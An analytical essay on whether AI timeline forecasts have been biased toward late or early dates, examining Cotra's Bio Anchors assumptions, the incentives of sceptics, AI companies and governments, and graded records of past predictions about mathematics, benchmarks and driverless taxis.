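But Cotra also made some bold choices, such as expecting a company to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters a similar question about 2024, and their median answer was $35 million. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. According to Hadshar, putting the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model moves the median to about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow and computing prices to fall more slowly than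 she did. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, though the tournament's question about algorithms covered only image recognition.

If Cotra had wanted a date that would look respectable to forecasters like these, the obvious way to get one was to assume lower spending. Few people would have objected to $100 million. But among people who worried about AI, 2050 was a fairly ordinary date in 2020, so the superforecasters' views are weak evidence about whether her colleagues' opinions influenced her.

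The horizon gave Cotra the most freedom. Moving from the shortest to the longest changes the date by more than 16 years at 2.6-fold growth. Alexander answers that using only the most plausible comparison, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. So she probably didn't reach 2050 by giving weight to strange comparisons, though we can't tell from this how she would have weighted them if the answer had been 2030.

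Another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to the value he thought correct, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people should admit that they start with an intuition and choose the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, but he thought the model had changed his own intuitions, although he found it hard to be sure.

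### The argument about social pressure

In the comments under Alexander's review, one reader suggested that social pressure had largely fixed the report's conclusion in advance. The reader argued that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deception. This differs from the unequal-blame model, in which a forecaster believes one date and reports a later one.

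The reader's main evidence was that Cotra later changed her estimate in the same direction as opinion around her. So did Joe Carlsmith, whose report for the same foundation had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at only 5%. Cotra wrote in 2022 that her new date came mostly from thinking and talking with people "rather than updates from events in the world". The reader saw no reason why more thinking should happen to change estimates in the direction opinion was already moving. But the reader also said the timing was a problem for this theory, because both changed their estimates before ChatGPT came out and opinion shifted most.

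Alexander answered that he had considered this explanation but believed it less after looking more closely. Cotra had little freedom to choose a different number because the study she used was the only one available, and almost everything else in the model was right. She had admitted to rounding down, but he thought the forecast would still have been much too late if she had rounded up.

The table partly supports him. Shading by the same factor in the other direction gives 15.4 years, which is about four years too long instead of ten. But Cotra had slightly more to choose from than he says. She knew of a 2013 paper by Katja Grace on algorithmic progress in six fields, but chose not to study it in detail because most of it predated deep learning. Christiano, who was advising her, told her it implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra's own figures, 24 to 42 months, started near the middle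 of that range and went past its slow end.

The reader rightly replied that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that made the forecast earlier, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. A careful person could therefore have built a reasonable version of the model with an earlier date, whatever the evidence on algorithms. But this shows only that Cotra could have been influenced, not that she was.

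Her later change of mind is also weak evidence of pressure. Suppose she had a 90% chance of moving in the same direction as the mood if social pressure was guiding her, and an 80% chance if she was only following good arguments, since good arguments also change the mood. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of pressure at 53%.

### Pressure from the foundation

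Open Philanthropy asked for the report, and the foundation's opinion mattered. Alexander estimated in an earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, that Open Philanthropy controlled most of the money in AI safety. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report's method influenced his timelines more than anything except his trust in other people.

Karnofsky had also written in 2021 that he preferred to "err on the conservative side" with such estimates, and that his own dates were similar to the report's. This is the clearest statement of caution from anyone at the foundation. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised by the word "conservative", arguing that the conservative assumption for someone trying to prevent a disaster is an early date, because it leaves less time to prepare. Karnofsky seems to have meant that a dramatic claim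 needs stronger evidence. Brysse and colleagues found that climate scientists tend to apply the same standard.

We can't infer from his preference that he pressed Cotra to share it. She wrote that her conclusions were her own, and that the report didn't represent the views of the foundation or of Christiano and Dario Amodei, the advisers whose discussions had led to it. One defender of the report recalled footnotes saying that advisers she respected expected AI sooner. If so, she knew that at least some of the people whose opinions mattered to her would accept an early date.

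Yudkowsky blames the foundation more than Cotra. He says that when an institution selects or rewards people for having a certain opinion, he would rather blame whoever did the selecting than the people themselves. Another commenter suggested that a bureaucracy can assign a long report to someone who will very sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it. On this account, nothing in Cotra's spreadsheet would look dishonest, because the pressure would have acted through the choice of author, before she started work.

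One way to test this theory would be to check whether other researchers the foundation chose also gave dates that were too late. Davidson's model did assume growth that was too slow, but he built it partly on Cotra's, so it hardly counts as a second case. A better test would also include people the foundation considered but didn't choose.

### How to tell pressure from honest caution

An honest forecaster and one under pressure could both have written Cotra's paragraph about shading. If someone corrected one of their inputs, the honest forecaster would let the date move, while the one under pressure would find a reason to change a second input and restore the original date.

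Cotra's 2022 revision is a small piece of evidence that caution was not holding her forecast at 2050. She had learned that newer chips were 2 to 3 times more powerful than the ones she had used as a reference, that large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than she had assumed, and that they used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together, these corrections meant a dollar bought 6 to 14 times as much computation, which moves the forecast date about two or three years earlier. She also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which moves it later. If she had been protecting the 2050 date, she could have let that change cancel the corrections, but she moved her median ten years earlier, months before ChatGPT was released.

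That makes it less likely that she was defending a fixed date in 2022, but she may have felt more pressure in 2020. The saved versions of her spreadsheet could help settle this. If she chose the slower halving times before the model first produced a median, she can't have chosen them to correct an embarrassing result. If an early version gave 2038 and she then raised the halving times, F and the horizons one after another until the median reached 2050, the reader's theory would look much stronger. It would also help to know whether she looked as hard for mistakes when the model gave a late date as when it gave an early one.

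Cotra may have made the error about algorithms simply because she spent little time on them. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that most of her time had gone into estimating how much computation transformative AI would need. In her 2020 announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphics widely. Nobody in 2020 had measured how fast algorithms for the most advanced AI were improving, so even if Cotra was under pressure to protect her conclusion, she couldn't have known that this was the input to neglect.

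## Do sceptics and companies gain from saying that AGI is far off?

Cotra's critics suspected her of settling on a date that her colleagues would find reasonable. Professional sceptics have more obvious incentives. Some sell books and newsletters to people who enjoy seeing hype debunked, and others run companies that will do better if today's leading approach to AI fails. But several of the best-known critics of AI rarely discuss when AGI will arrive, so their incentives are relevant to timelines only if their claims about AI bear on that question.

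### What sceptics claim

A sceptic may claim that AGI is far off, that current methods will never reach it, that companies oversell today's products, or that AI companies won't earn back what they spend. Many sceptics believe all four, but a person can consistently accept any one and reject the rest.

Doubt about current methods leads to a late forecast only if the sceptic also expects better methods to take a long time to find. Gary Marcus, whose criticism of deep learning featured in Taylor's essay, thinks that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are the wrong approach. But he told Communications of the ACM that someone will eventually have a better idea, and that it "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". Another sceptic might be certain that LLMs will fail, but expect a replacement in three years and AGI seven years after that. Her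 forecast would be 2036, well before the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

Complaints about today's products have even less to do with when AGI will arrive, because a company can oversell a chatbot whether AGI is 3 years away or 50.

The claim about money matters indirectly, because AI companies buy computing power with investors' money. In the measurements behind Alexander's review of Bio Anchors, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. If a crash stopped spending from growing, but algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the price of computation kept halving every 2.5 years, effective compute would grow only about 4-fold a year. Five years of growth at the earlier rate would then take 8.6 years. The delay would be longer if having less computing power also slowed researchers' progress on algorithms. Alexander guesses that a collapse in investment would cause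 a delay of only a year or two, because a rich company such as Google could hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply.

Ed Zitron, a publicist and one of the most widely cited critics of the AI industry, writes mostly about money. Even if he is right that AI companies are heading for a crash, the crash may delay AGI only slightly.

### An audience for doubt

Sarah Constantin described scepticism as a business strategy in the 2019 argument over Taylor's essay. She thought people in the field were preparing in different ways for a collapse in hype and funding. In her account, Marcus was positioning himself as a sceptic who was still in the AI business, so that when the money ran out, his companies would look like AI that even a sceptic could trust. She wasn't accusing him of lying, and thought an expert could follow this strategy while saying only true things, by choosing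 which ones to emphasise.

Six years later, in a comment that is apparently also hers, she wrote that she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact and that people who promoted AI had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. She also no longer thought that the public figures she had named said only true things, a change she blamed on polarisation. Constantin's mistake is useful evidence because she worked on practical uses of deep learning, so she had little obvious reason to underrate them.

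The funding crash she expected didn't come in time to test her theory about Marcus, but sceptics have found another way to benefit, through newsletters, podcasts and books. Marcus had over 123,000 newsletter subscribers in November 2026. *The Man Calling Bullshit on the AI Boom* (Molloy, 2025) reports that Zitron's newsletter started with 300 readers. By his own count, it had about 88,500 at the end of 2025. His premium edition costs $70 a year, so if one reader in 20 paid for it, he would take in about $310,000 a year before fees. *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025) quotes a magazine profile saying that Zitron's podcast had reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows. He also has a book due in 2027. Hanna and Bender published both an essay on the "myth" of AGI and a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025.

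An audience can affect what a writer is willing to say. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a critical review of Zitron's forecasts, quotes the computer security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks hardly anyone gets invited onto podcasts for saying that AI has some merit and is partly hype. In his account, a writer who takes a provocative position gets more attention and becomes more provocative, until the opinion is "a personal brand" that the writer can no longer change.

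This theory predicts that successful sceptics will be slow to admit progress, and Zitron's record fits. According to the review, he said in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. He admitted limited improvement only in mid-2026. But a writer who judges AI by its profits could sincerely miss improvements in its abilities. Zitron's financial reasoning is also poor, according to the review, which suggests a more general problem than a bias about AGI.

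Readers also reward confident predictions of rapid progress. The review compares Zitron with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011, and whose admirers still credit him with 86% accuracy. Having an audience therefore gives a writer a reason to make confident predictions and stick to them, but whether the writer predicts fast or slow progress depends on which audience they found first.

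Sceptics' readers may not care much about dates. None of the 12 most recent posts that Marcus listed in mid-November 2026 had AGI in its title. He wrote about a fall in the stock market, attacks on American banks by AI agents, and a meeting with the Pope. A subscriber who wants to know whether the AI bubble is bursting might cancel if Marcus announced that LLMs worked after all, but probably wouldn't if he moved his AGI forecast five years earlier.

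### Rival routes to AGI

Marcus also favours a competing approach called neurosymbolic AI. It combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI programs. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he complains that when everyone invests in LLMs, "any alternative approach that might be better gets starved out". If LLMs stalled, some of that money would presumably go to the alternatives.

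That gives Marcus a reason to say that LLMs will fail, but not that AGI is remote. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argues that LLMs probably won't deliver the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI could. Lipton, the professor who said in 2019 that Taylor had quoted him out of context, complained that Marcus liked to talk optimistically about AGI in the fairly near future.

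Yann LeCun has a much larger financial stake in a rival approach. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Oreskovic (2026) reports that the company is betting that LLMs are the wrong tool for building truly intelligent machines, and that its $1.03 billion seed round was Europe's largest ever. LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

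A founder in his position has good reason to want investors to doubt LLMs, but he also wants them to expect results from his own company soon. Suppose investors want a return of 20% a year. A success five years from now is worth about 15 times as much to them today as the same success 20 years from now, since 1.2 to the power of 15 is about 15. His ideal message is that AGI is far away for his rivals and fairly close for him. (World models could earn money from robots or smart glasses long before AGI, which makes its date less important to him.)

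His investors don't have to agree with him about LLMs. Nvidia, which invested in AMI, sells the chips that LLM companies use, so it can profit whichever approach works.

LeCun's scepticism also came before his company, AMI. In 2019 he was already saying that truly intelligent machines were very far away, and he kept criticising LLMs while Meta was spending heavily on them. In eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*, he explains that he left because Meta had to catch up with the rest of the industry on LLMs, "which is not my interest". AMI therefore can't explain why he became a sceptic, but it could make him slower to change his mind, because he would have to tell investors that they had paid for a mistake, whereas a Meta scientist who came to believe in LLMs could have moved to another project.

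Rival approaches are also hard to judge because people disagree about what counts as a current method. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argues that AI companies have quietly begun to use symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. If he is right, companies have already taken some of the steps he thought AGI needed, and his timeline should get shorter. But he could still say that pure LLMs had failed even if a hybrid built around an LLM reached AGI next year. Anyone who uses his view as a forecast needs to know whether he means LLMs alone or LLMs combined with other programs.

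### What scepticism costs

Sceptics reply that people make far more money from optimism. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, estimated that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that AI would keep improving as companies made it bigger. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, reports that by October 2025 Marcus was calling the belief that AGI is close "literally a trillion dollar bet".

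Even if Zitron's newsletter brings in $310,000 a year, that is tiny compared with these sums. But most of the trillion dollars pays for chips and buildings, and a forecaster can't collect it just by predicting that AGI will come soon. To know whether money affects one person's views, we would have to compare what that person could earn as an optimist and as a sceptic. An engineer who turns down an offer from OpenAI gives up a lot of money, while a columnist with no offer gives up very little by being a sceptic and may even earn more, because there are already many optimists.

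This comparison favours Marcus. He founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and sold it to Uber, so he could probably have raised money for another one during the boom. Joyner (2017), in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*, shows that he was already known as a doubter years before he had a newsletter audience. Marcus traces one of his main criticisms, that neural networks struggle with situations unlike those they were trained on, to work he published in 1998.

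In *Thank You*, an undated message to readers, Zitron calls his newsletter "a kind of side project" and says he still runs a public relations firm during the day. Most of the firm's clients are technology companies, some of them in AI, according to Longreads (2025). Attacking the industry could therefore win him subscribers but lose him clients, and people outside the firm can't easily tell which effect is larger.

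Sceptics can also lose the respect of their colleagues. Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society that a 2022 paper, in which he argued that making models bigger would not solve their core problems, "basically got me excommunicated from the AI field". This is his own account, and claims of persecution can help a contrarian's public reputation, but it is consistent with the hostile replies that Taylor collected in 2019. Marcus has since regained some respect. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whose best-known essay argues for relying on computing power, later praised him for being the first to argue that LLMs have limits. Zitron has become more respectable too. In January 2026, *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust* (Rose, 2026) described him as no longer the outsider he once was.

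Some sceptics don't expect AGI to be very distant. Marcus stands by his prediction that it won't arrive by 2029, which still allows for AGI in 2030. LeCun said in December 2024 that AGI was at least five to six years away, according to *杨立昆*, a page about him on the Chinese news site DoNews. That is a minimum, so his median could be much later, but someone trying to make AGI sound remote would probably have given a higher minimum. Other sceptics expect a longer wait. In a conversation with Marcus, the software engineer Grady Booch doubted that AGI would arrive in anyone's lifetime, while Marcus said that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the next 75 years.

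### Present harms and slow adoption

People who study the harm AI is already doing have another possible reason to prefer late dates for AGI. They compete for grants, press coverage and officials' time with people worried about AGI. If lawmakers believe that AGI is decades away, they may spend more of this year on biased algorithms and copyright.

The incentive exists, but a campaigner can act on it without predicting a late date. Hanna and Bender argue that the term AGI is too vague to be useful, which lets them object to spending on it without making a forecast. A campaigner who cares about workers could easily gain from an early date, because the case for new labour laws is stronger if AI will replace most office staff in five years rather than 50.

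Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, reach a late date by an argument that readers can assess without knowing their motives. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will transform the economy over decades. As *Lab vs. Life* explains in a commentary on the essay, they don't dispute that AI will be a big deal. They expect its effects to be slow because researchers' methods have to become products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. People have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

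Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about AI's effects, so it could be right even if AI that can do nearly all intellectual work arrives much sooner. Someone who treats "decades" as their date for AGI confuses what AI can do with what people have used it for. The main weakness in their argument is the comparison with electricity. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but an AI that can do everything a remote employee does could start work in an office that already has remote employees. It might even help its employer reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that customers, courts and regulators would still adapt at human speed.

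They also have a book and a newsletter, so a suspicious reader could accuse them of writing to please their audience, but that wouldn't help anyone judge how quickly hospitals adopt software.

### Companies with reasons to say both

AI companies can gain from early and late dates for AGI at the same time. An investor will pay more for a share of AGI if it is close, and a talented researcher is more likely to join now if she thinks the important work will be over in three years. Kulveit suggested that a late date helps to keep regulators away. It may also calm customers who fear for their jobs.

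An executive can sometimes encourage investors and reassure workers in the same interview by choosing a suitable definition of AGI. Buntz reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Huang meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He then put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at 0%. If AGI has to do nearly all intellectual work, his 0% estimate implies that it doesn't exist yet, and he gave no date for it.

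OpenAI's leaders have changed their emphasis. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In August, just after GPT-5 had disappointed many users, he told the business channel CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". The change could be due to the different audiences, or to the seven months and disappointing product between the two statements. Calling the term unhelpful also doesn't imply a later date. By April 2026, Buntz reports, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman was saying that the company was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI and would have it within the next couple of years.

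Microsoft had an unusually direct interest in AGI arriving late. Under terms that OpenAI published in 2023, Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. An early declaration would have hurt Microsoft by freeing OpenAI from having to license its later technology to the company. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Dwarkesh Patel that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He preferred to wait for the world economy to grow by 10% a year.

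Nadella and Altman were describing the same technology a month apart, and each said what we would expect given his company's side of the contract. But Nadella's objection is also sensible, because a company shouldn't be the judge of whether it has built AGI. The contract rewarded him for disputing a declaration of AGI, whatever he privately believed about the date. In October 2025 the two companies changed the terms, agreeing that an independent panel would verify any declaration and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. If the old contract had shaped Nadella's opinion, he should have become less dismissive of claims of AGI after the change.

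Governments also have mixed incentives. Krishnan called imminent AGI a harmful distraction while advising an administration that, as Axios reported, wanted to develop AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of China. An official can honestly believe both that AI will be enormously useful and that AGI is remote. This combination is also convenient, since it justifies spending on AI without justifying strict rules for it. LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, takes a similar position. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he told an interviewer he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's Dario Amodei deluded.

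Legal documents might make a better comparison than interviews. In October 2026 Marcus wrote about a draft of Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so the company has a strong reason not to promise AGI too early. It also has to disclose serious risks, which gives it a reason not to hide an early date it expects. A researcher could compare the statements about future AI in the final version with those Anthropic's executives made to journalists, recruits and lawmakers in the same month, using one definition of AGI throughout.

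## Have past forecasts erred toward late or early dates?

If dread, embarrassment or a career built on scepticism makes forecasts too late, most old forecasts should have given dates later than the actual ones, and the people under the most pressure should have been late by the widest margin. Company leaders, who gain more from optimism, should have given dates that were too early. Nobody can check this against AGI itself, but forecasters have also predicted when computers would win at chess, drive taxis, pass maths tests and solve famous problems, and we can compare many of those dates with what happened.

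### Errors that can't show up yet

Until AGI arrives, an AGI forecast can be shown wrong only if its date was too early. A list of failed AGI predictions will therefore make forecasters seem to err toward early dates, whether or not they usually do.

Recent long-range forecasts about narrower tasks have the opposite problem. Suppose a survey gives ten tasks a median of 20 years each, and each task has the same chance of happening every year until it happens. Each then has about a 10% chance of happening within three years. Even if the survey is perfectly calibrated, someone who scores it after three years should expect to find one task that happened at least 17 years before its median. None of the other nine can offset it by being late yet, because their medians haven't passed.

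The form of a prediction also affects which errors a track record can show. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only by being too early, and AI advances that the report didn't predict don't lower its score.

### What AI researchers expected

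AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, whose respondents had all recently published at one of six leading venues. AI Impacts offered them $50 each and told them it would anonymise the results. Respondents gave three points on their timeline for each milestone they were asked about. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves.

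The survey used two question formats. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others estimated its probability within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 gives them equal weight. Using only one format could have shifted the field's apparent median by about a decade, even with no change in respondents' beliefs.

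The combined date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then moved to 2047 a year later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, which found no significant change in their dates for human-level AI, although they had come to expect many smaller milestones sooner. The only one of these long-range forecasts that can be checked so far is the 2016 survey's 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025. It didn't arrive, which was the likelier outcome under that forecast.

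The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks. Respondents thought AI would need 22 years (until 2045) to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years (until 2050) to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

The second date is inconsistent with the survey's main result. Respondents gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence, which can do *every* task better than people, would exist by 2047. Taken together, they expected it three years before AI could do this one task. Few of them had a chance to notice, because each person saw only some of the questions. But the inconsistency suggests that many respondents were guessing about mathematics, which leaves less for an incentive to explain.

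### Mathematics came early

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. The problem had been open for about 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

The forecast was about 24 years too late, and the result matches the survey's wording unusually well. Respondents had to imagine giving an AI a list of long-unsolved problems and letting it solve one without further human input. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model all six remaining Millennium problems. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once, and after about 88 hours they had solved one.

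There is a dispute about how much the model drew on other people's work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models. The dispute affects who gets credit, but it would not move the date of the outcome anywhere near 2050.

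Ten weeks later Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the search himself (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026), so this proof fits the survey's question less well than the first.

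The question about publishable theorems is harder to score. OpenAI released 706 significant results in a single day in October, but the survey also required the AI to routinely come up with the theorems itself. If we count the milestone as achieved in 2026, the error is about 19 years.

Forecasters who answered much later were also surprised. The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to 277 experts on its panel between August 18 and September 15, 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The figure for 2030 was 20%, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Interpolating between the two puts the even-odds date at about 2037, but the event happened within 13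 months of the survey.

Even after the first problem was solved, superforecasters on the panel gave only a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of 2026. A 10% forecast isn't a mistake just because the event happens, since one in ten such events should happen.

### A contest and a tournament

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, paid for a forecasting contest on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school maths competitions. At the time, the best AI solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters' median guess for mid-2025 was 52%. Steinhardt thought this was surprisingly high, and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. In mid-2022 Google announced a model that scored 50.3%, so progress that the forecasters had expected to take four years took about one.

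In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that the results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that the experts he talked to also underestimated progress. One possible explanation is that the forecasters didn't try very hard. The prize pool for each benchmark was $5,000, spread over four years of questions and 60 to 70 people, or less than $100 per person.

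The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test from June to October 2022, a tournament with rewards for accuracy. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on particular risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions could be scored by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the eventual outcome, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

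| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off every time.

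The same people made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. So these forecasters didn't underrate technology in general. In both fields, though, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them worse at predicting AI and better at predicting hydrogen.

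### Promises that came due

AI's founders made far larger errors in the other direction, predicting dates that were too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem within the same ten years. A program settled an open question in algebra in 1996, but few mathematicians would have called it important. Forecasts about much the same ability have therefore been wrong by decades in both directions.

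In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That is close to a forecast of AGI by 1985, which was at least 41 years too early.

Carmakers have also predicted dates that were too early. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless car with no steering wheel for ride services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, found that only Waymo and Zoox were running driverless taxis in American cities in mid-2026. He wrote that Tesla's taxis still had a human driver in the car or in another one following it.

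Musk had money at stake, since the promise of robotaxis supported Tesla's share price. Simon, an academic, had some reason to impress funders, but it was also easy to predict human-level machines too early when his field had just taught computers to prove theorems and play draughts.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI." By September 2026 it had settled five. The only hit was the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The other four were all too early:

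- Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years
- Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025
- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Three of the four come from people who run AI companies, as Taylor would have predicted. But a site that collects widely publicized predictions will mostly contain early ones, because "AI won't replace radiologists soon" wasn't news. Less publicized expectations at the same companies could be too late. After OpenAI gave its model the six Millennium problems, the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

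Hinton is a useful case because his statements pointed both ways. He was too early about radiology, yet he was also one of the researchers whom Krakovna cited in 2019 for saying that AGI was far away. If a single incentive had shaped everything he said about AI, we would expect more consistency. (He also talked about how well AI would read scans, and AI can outdo people at that long before a hospital can run without radiologists.)

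The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concluded that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed over the scenario's first nine months. The world at the end of December 2025 was therefore roughly where the scenario had put it at the end of September, so the predictions were about three months too early.

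The individual predictions erred in both directions. On a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario's forecast was a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75% instead of 65%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the group didn't want these to dominate the result.

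An outsider might have graded the scenario more harshly or leniently, and it was never the group's median forecast. Still, a three-month error over nine months is small compared with the other errors, and the group has published its grading in enough detail for others to redo the calculations.

The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made another early forecast, AGI by 2027, which is still unresolved. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's main predictions to be on track and one clearly wrong, with four others open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that freely available models would fade away, has little to do with the date of AGI.

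### The sceptics' record

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several companies, is one of the few sceptics to grade his own dated predictions. He published dozens on January 1, 2018, about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and has reviewed them every year since. Most have the form "no earlier than" some year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes sooner, so "no earlier than 2021" is correct even if the event never happens. These predictions can therefore show that Brooks was too pessimistic, but usually not that he was too optimistic.

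Most of his dates have held up. He said that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 10 large American cities before 2025, and Waymo was in five in 2025. He also said that they wouldn't reach 50 cities before 2028, and that robots wouldn't be able to help old people wash and get out of bed before then. In the summer of 2026 he declared that both predictions would hold.

Brooks seems to have been wrong about driverless taxis. He predicted that before 2032, no large American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off, even within a limited area. Waymo's passengers can already do this. Brooks objects that Waymo's cars aren't driverless, because remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. His description of the service is fair, but he agreed to count such cars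 when he scored his prediction about 50 cities, where counting them couldn't prove him wrong. By that standard, his 2032 date was at least seven years too late.

He was also too optimistic several times. He expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and a ban on human drivers in a large area of some city by 2031. He now thinks the second prediction is in grave danger of being wrong. He also says he "got sucked into the hype" about people on Mars. Someone whose reputation depended only on deflating hype probably wouldn't have made these mistakes.

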